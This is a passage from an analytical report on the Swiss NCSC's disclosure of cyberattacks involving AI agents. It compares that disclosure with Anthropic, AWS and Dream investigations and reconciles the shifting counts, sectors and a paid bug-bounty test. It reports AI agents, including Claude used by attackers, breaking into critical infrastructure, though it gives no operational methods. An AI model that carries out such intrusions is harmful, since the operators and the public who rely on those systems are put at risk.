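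Agents have since worked in larger teams. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes how one person used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The number of agents in an attack is therefore a poor indicator of how many people were behind it.

### What the Swiss office disclosed by comparison

The NCSC told the public much less about its evidence than the investigators in these cases did.

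| | Anthropic | AWS | Dream | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed directly | The attackers' use of Claude | Plans, code and stolen data on an open server | Agents' logs and other files in an archive | Not published |
| Inferred | Claude's share of the work; state sponsorship | AI authorship of code; attacker's skill and motive | Autonomy of the whole attack; a Chinese-language operator | Not published |
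| AI product | Claude | At least two commercial services, unnamed | Hermes and OpenClaw; model unknown | A class of tool; no product linked to a case |
| Human role | Chose targets and approved key steps | Ran the operation with extensive AI help | Very limited, according to Dream; part of a hybrid attack, according to Taiwan | Not specified |
| Outside check | No public indicators | Two published addresses, one of which led to CyberStrikeAI | Taiwan confirmed AI agents, but described a hybrid attack | Indicators for infrastructure operators only |

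A reader who doubts that AI was involved in the attacks elsewhere can argue that clumsy comments are weak evidence of AI authorship, or that an agent's log may exaggerate its success. The Swiss notice offers no comparable evidence, so the reader has to decide how far to trust the NCSC. The NCSC sells no security products, so it had less to gain commercially from blaming AI agents than a security company would.

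The details that emerged after the notice concern the victims and outcomes, so they do not help to establish that an agent was involved. Constantin reports that three of the five known attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, two of them successfully. The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026) adds that, according to SRF, the affected sectors included electricity, water and telecommunications.

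Timing probably explains part of the difference. The NCSC published its warning within days of receiving its first reports, whereas Anthropic published about two months after detection, and Dream more than a month after the attack. A detailed forensic account would have delayed the NCSC's warning, which was meant mainly to persuade organisations to protect themselves. The NCSC could still publish more once investigators finish their work.

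Leaving out victims' names is also not always enough to protect them. Dream withheld the name of the country, but a newspaper identified it almost at once. Only three of the first five Swiss targets were infrastructure operators, so details such as the type of server and the date of the attack might be enough for a journalist or a competitor to recognise one of them. But Anthropic described the basis of its findings without identifying any victims. The NCSC could probably do the same by stating only whether its evidence came from a tool's signature, an attacker's server or behaviour in the logs.

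## Why the office called these the first confirmed cases

The NCSC called these the first cases because it had never before received a report of an attack carried out with an AI agent, or confirmed one. It did not claim that these were the first such attacks to happen in Switzerland, although several news outlets wrote as if it had. The office has not published its criteria for confirming a case, and the totals it gave over the next two weeks seem to cover different groups of victims.

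### First attack, first report and first confirmation

Suppose an AI agent broke into a Swiss company's server in September, and the company cleaned up the damage without realising that an agent had caused it. In November, another company told the NCSC that an agent had attacked it, and an analyst found the evidence convincing. The November case would be the first reported and confirmed, but the first attack would have happened two months earlier.

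In its notice, the NCSC said it had received its "first reports" in recent days and had confirmed cases "for the first time". The German version by BACS has *erstmals* in both places. The word "first" appears near the country's name only in the title, where the claim is limited to "confirmed" cases.

Some journalists kept to this. Netzwoche's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten erreichen die Schweiz* (2026) reported that the federal government had received such reports for the first time, and Swiss IT Magazine's *BACS bestätigt erfolgreiche Hackerangriffe von KI-Agenten* said that the office had confirmed successful attacks for the first time. Others described the attacks themselves as the first. Kleinschmidt wrote that agents had attacked critical infrastructure in Switzerland for the first time. Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) says in its introduction that attacks were "reported" for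 the first time, and in the next sentence that they were "carried out" for the first time. The headline of Corriere del Ticino's *Per la prima volta ciberattacchi alle infrastrutture critiche* (2026) leaves out AI and announces the first cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, although operators had filed 200 mandatory reports in the first half of the year alone.

There is no public evidence of an earlier attack by an agent in Switzerland, but one probably occurred. Attackers elsewhere were using CyberStrikeAI by January 2026 and ARTEX by August, and tools that search the internet for weak systems are unlikely to skip one country. According to the NCSC's *Mandatory caller ID is proving effective* (2026), a press release on its half-yearly report, hacking accounted for around 26 per cent of the mandatory reports in the first half of 2026, or about 52 cases. An agent could have gone unrecognised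 in any of them.

Better recognition may explain the timing as much as new attacks do. The FBI had released indicators for ARTEX on 13 November. YAC News reports that ten days later Italy's incident response team, CSIRT Italia, named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI among four tools that attackers had used to compromise a large number of Italian systems within a few hours. Anyone reading a Swiss victim's logs that week knew better what to look for than they would have in the spring. The NCSC has not linked its cases to the Italian campaigns.

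### What the office had said about AI before

The office's reports had already discussed AI, but mainly as an aid to fraud. The NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2025/1* said that the main threats facing Switzerland had remained the same, although attackers kept changing their methods. In March 2026, *Semi-Annual Report 2025/2* similarly called the core threats "largely unchanged" but noted developments in how attackers carried them out and combined them.

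In its August press release, the office added that the use of AI to personalise fraud, which the previous report had already highlighted, was increasing. The federal government was also preparing for AI in attacks more generally. Digital Watch's *Switzerland advances National Cyberstrategy implementation* describes a progress report that covers measures against AI-assisted threats and the use of AI in defence.

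The NCSC's summary of its August half-yearly report does not mention AI agents. AI's role therefore changed in November. In the fraud cases, a model helped write something that a person had to believe, whereas in the new cases it helped break into a computer. The office described threats as "largely unchanged" in March but reported a "clear shift" in November.

In August, the office had written that nobody had yet carried out targeted cyber sabotage against Swiss critical infrastructure, and that statement still held. The office has not described any of the agent cases as sabotage, meaning an attempt to disrupt or destroy. Its director said the cases had caused no major outages.

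### What "confirmed" could mean

To confirm a case like this, an office has to be satisfied that an attack took place and that an AI agent took part in it. The attack is usually easier to establish. For the agent, "confirmed" could rest on anything from weak evidence, such as a security firm's plausible conclusion, to much stronger evidence, such as instructions recovered from the attacker's server. The office has not said what would be enough.

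The office published its notice within days of the first reports, which suggests that its standard for confirming a case could be met quickly. Searching a log for a known label takes minutes. A full forensic examination can take weeks, and the one in Lugano had produced no published result by 7 December. The office probably did not wait for such an examination in every case, although a company that reported voluntarily could have finished its own investigation before it came forward.

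The later totals may also rest on a looser standard than the early ones. The notice and the director's interview both concerned confirmed cases, and the director's figure of five is the last that journalists clearly described that way. On 2 December Netzwoche wrote that the office had confirmed attacks on ten institutions, but the web address of the SRF article it cites contains the words "ten reported cases". By 7 December Inside IT wrote of twelve *Meldungen*, or reports. Victims send these in, and some of the twelve may not yet have been checked.

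### Schütz's interview and the NZZ am Sonntag report

Florian Schütz gave the first figures in an interview with SRF. Constantin dates the interview to Thursday 26 November, and YAC News dates it to the evening before. Cedar News' *Fünf bestätigte Fälle* (2026), which repeats parts of SRF's report in German, appeared at about 7:15 that Thursday morning, Swiss time, so the interview probably went out on Wednesday evening, or else very early on Thursday.

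Schütz said the office had confirmed five cases, all reported in the previous few days. Attackers had got into systems in four of them. Three of the targets operated critical infrastructure, and two of those attacks succeeded. Small and medium-sized companies had been hacked too. He said the office would not name the victims because they have the right to speak for themselves.

The published accounts of the interview do not explain "first" or "confirmed", or how anyone recognised the agents. Neither do other media's accounts of the reporting in the *NZZ am Sonntag*, a Sunday newspaper that, according to Inside IT, was the first to report the higher figures of early December. When the news agency Keystone-SDA followed up, a spokesperson for the office gave numbers, sectors and outcomes but declined to discuss individual incidents.

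### The counts from 24 November to 7 December

| Date in 2026 | Source of the figure | What it covers | Total | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | NCSC notice | Attacks known to the office, in at least two sectors | Not published | All |
| 25 or 26 November | Schütz to SRF, in Constantin | Confirmed cases, including three against critical infrastructure | 5 | 4, including 2 against critical infrastructure |
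| 2 December | The office to SRF, in Netzwoche | Institutions in four sectors | 10 | 3 |
| 7 December | Spokesperson to Keystone-SDA, in Inside IT | Reports of attacks on critical infrastructure | 12 | At least 4, including a paid test |

The first discrepancy is small. On 24 November every known attack had succeeded, and a day or two later one in five had failed. Schütz's figures show that the failed attack was the third one on critical infrastructure. If two of the four successful attacks were on infrastructure operators, the other two must have been on the two small and medium-sized companies, the only remaining targets. The operator may have reported the failed attack after the office had finished the notice, or the office may have left it out because it was writing about break-ins.

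The drop from four successes to three is harder to explain, because the total doubled in the same week and a count of successful break-ins should not fall. The more likely explanation is that the figure of 2 December covers only critical infrastructure and leaves out the companies that reported voluntarily. The office could also have decided that one of the four had failed or had not involved an agent.

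The breakdowns support this. Netzwoche listed six attacks on cantonal authorities, one on an IT service provider, one on an educational institution and two on financial companies. Five days later, Inside IT listed the same ten attacks and described them as part of the reports on critical infrastructure. The three successful attacks hit a cantonal authority, the IT provider and the educational institution, so the list omits at least one of the two companies hacked in November, and probably both.

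On this reading, the figures for critical infrastructure are consistent. The office knew of three attacks in late November, two of them successful. By 2 December it knew of ten, with three successful, and by 7 December it knew of twelve, with at least four successful. Adding the two companies would bring the total for all victims to at least 14 attacks by 7 December, at least six of them successful. The office has not published such a total, and it would be higher if more companies had reported attacks in the meantime.

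The reported success rate was also much lower after two weeks. Inside IT reported a "100% success rate" in its headline on 25 November. Among infrastructure operators, the rate was two in three when Schütz gave his interview and three in ten by 2 December. The warning may have led operators to report failed attempts that they would previously have ignored; attackers probably had not become less skilled within a week.

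Seven of the ten attacks known on 2 December failed, and an attacker who never gets in usually leaves no commands or files on the victim's system. Whoever recognised the agent in those seven must therefore have relied mainly on the requests that reached the victim from outside, the addresses they came from, or information from another victim or a partner. A label in the requests or an address on a list of known servers would be enough to prompt a report of an AI agent. So would a victim's impression that the requests were unusually fast and varied, though that is much weaker evidence.

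### The sectors and the missing report

The sector figures published on 7 December add up to eleven, although the office had received twelve reports:

| Target | Reports | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonal authorities | 6 | 1 |
| Financial service providers | 2 | 0 |
| IT service provider | 1 | 1 |
| Educational institution | 1 | 1 |
| Postal sector | 1 | 1, in a paid test |
| Not itemised | 1 | Not published |

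Keystone-SDA or Inside IT may have left out the twelfth report by mistake or to save space. The spokesperson may also have withheld it, because naming a sector with only a few operators could identify the victim. The missing report could describe another successful attack, so the total of four is a minimum.

The number of reports may also differ from the number of attacks. If an agent broke into an IT provider and used that access against a cantonal authority, both organisations might report it, and the same attack would appear in two rows of the table.

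Cantonal authorities submitted six of the twelve reports, whereas all of public administration, including communes, had submitted only 19.4 per cent of the mandatory reports in the first half of 2026. If each of the twelve had independently had that chance of coming from a public authority, six or more would have done so only about 2 per cent of the time. But the reports are probably not independent. One attacker working through a list of cantonal websites could account for all six, and so could one canton that recognised an agent and told the others what to search for. The figures are therefore a reason to look for a common cause.

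SRF mentioned electricity, water and telecommunications as examples of critical infrastructure, not as a list of the sectors affected. In the German text that Cedar News repeats, the sentence about electricity and water suppliers "or" telecoms providers contains the word *beispielsweise*, "for example". Constantin understood it that way, but The News International, citing SRF, reported that all three sectors were among those affected.

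The sentence is easy to misread as listing the sectors of the three affected operators, because it comes straight after the one about them and begins with *dazu gehören*, "these include". None of the eleven itemised reports in the later figures concerns an electricity, water or telecoms company. If the December list includes the three operators from November, as it should, at most one of them could have belonged to any of those sectors, and only if it was the one report that was not itemised. The office had declined to name sectors when Corriere del Ticino asked on 26 November.

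### The paid test in the postal sector

One of the successful attacks, in the postal sector, was part of a bug bounty programme and, as far as anyone has reported, was not a crime. According to Inside IT, the researchers were paid for the result.

The office still included the case among its reports of attacks with AI agents, perhaps with good reason. A researcher's agent shows as well as a criminal's that a system was vulnerable to such tools, and the legal definition of a cyberattack, as summarised earlier, does not mention permission. The operator may also have reported the intruder before finding out that it was taking part in the operator's own programme, since operators have only 24 hours to report an intruder they discover.

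The case shows that evidence of an AI agent is not enough to establish a crime. An investigator also has to find out who ran the agent, whether the owner had given that person permission, and whether the person stayed within the programme's rules.

The evidence of AI involvement may be unusually good in this case, because researchers normally have to explain how they got in before an organisation pays them. If they said they had used an agent, nobody had to infer it from the timing of requests. This would then be the easiest of the twelve cases to confirm, but the least useful as a sign of what criminals are doing. Excluding this case, the office had eleven reports from critical infrastructure and three known successes.

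Some of the failed attempts may also have come from curious students or from researchers without permission. The organisation usually cannot tell what someone would have done had they got in.

### Who was behind the attacks

Apart from the paid researchers, the people who ran the agents have not been publicly identified. Schütz told SRF that it was unclear who was responsible, and the early December figures included no names or suspected groups. The number of attackers is also unclear. One person could have directed agents against all six cantonal authorities, or six people could have downloaded the same tool.

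When Corriere del Ticino asked about the attackers' aims, the office answered in general terms. It said attackers might want to steal data, encrypt systems and extort money, or sell their access to other criminals, and that their motive is usually financial. It added that Switzerland's close ties to other Western states could make it a proxy target, depending on the geopolitical situation, or expose it to collateral damage from attacks abroad. Attackers might then also try to gather intelligence or disrupt operations.

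None of this was a finding about the reported cases, which the office declined to discuss. The office was satisfied that attackers had used AI agents, but it had not publicly attributed any attack to anyone.
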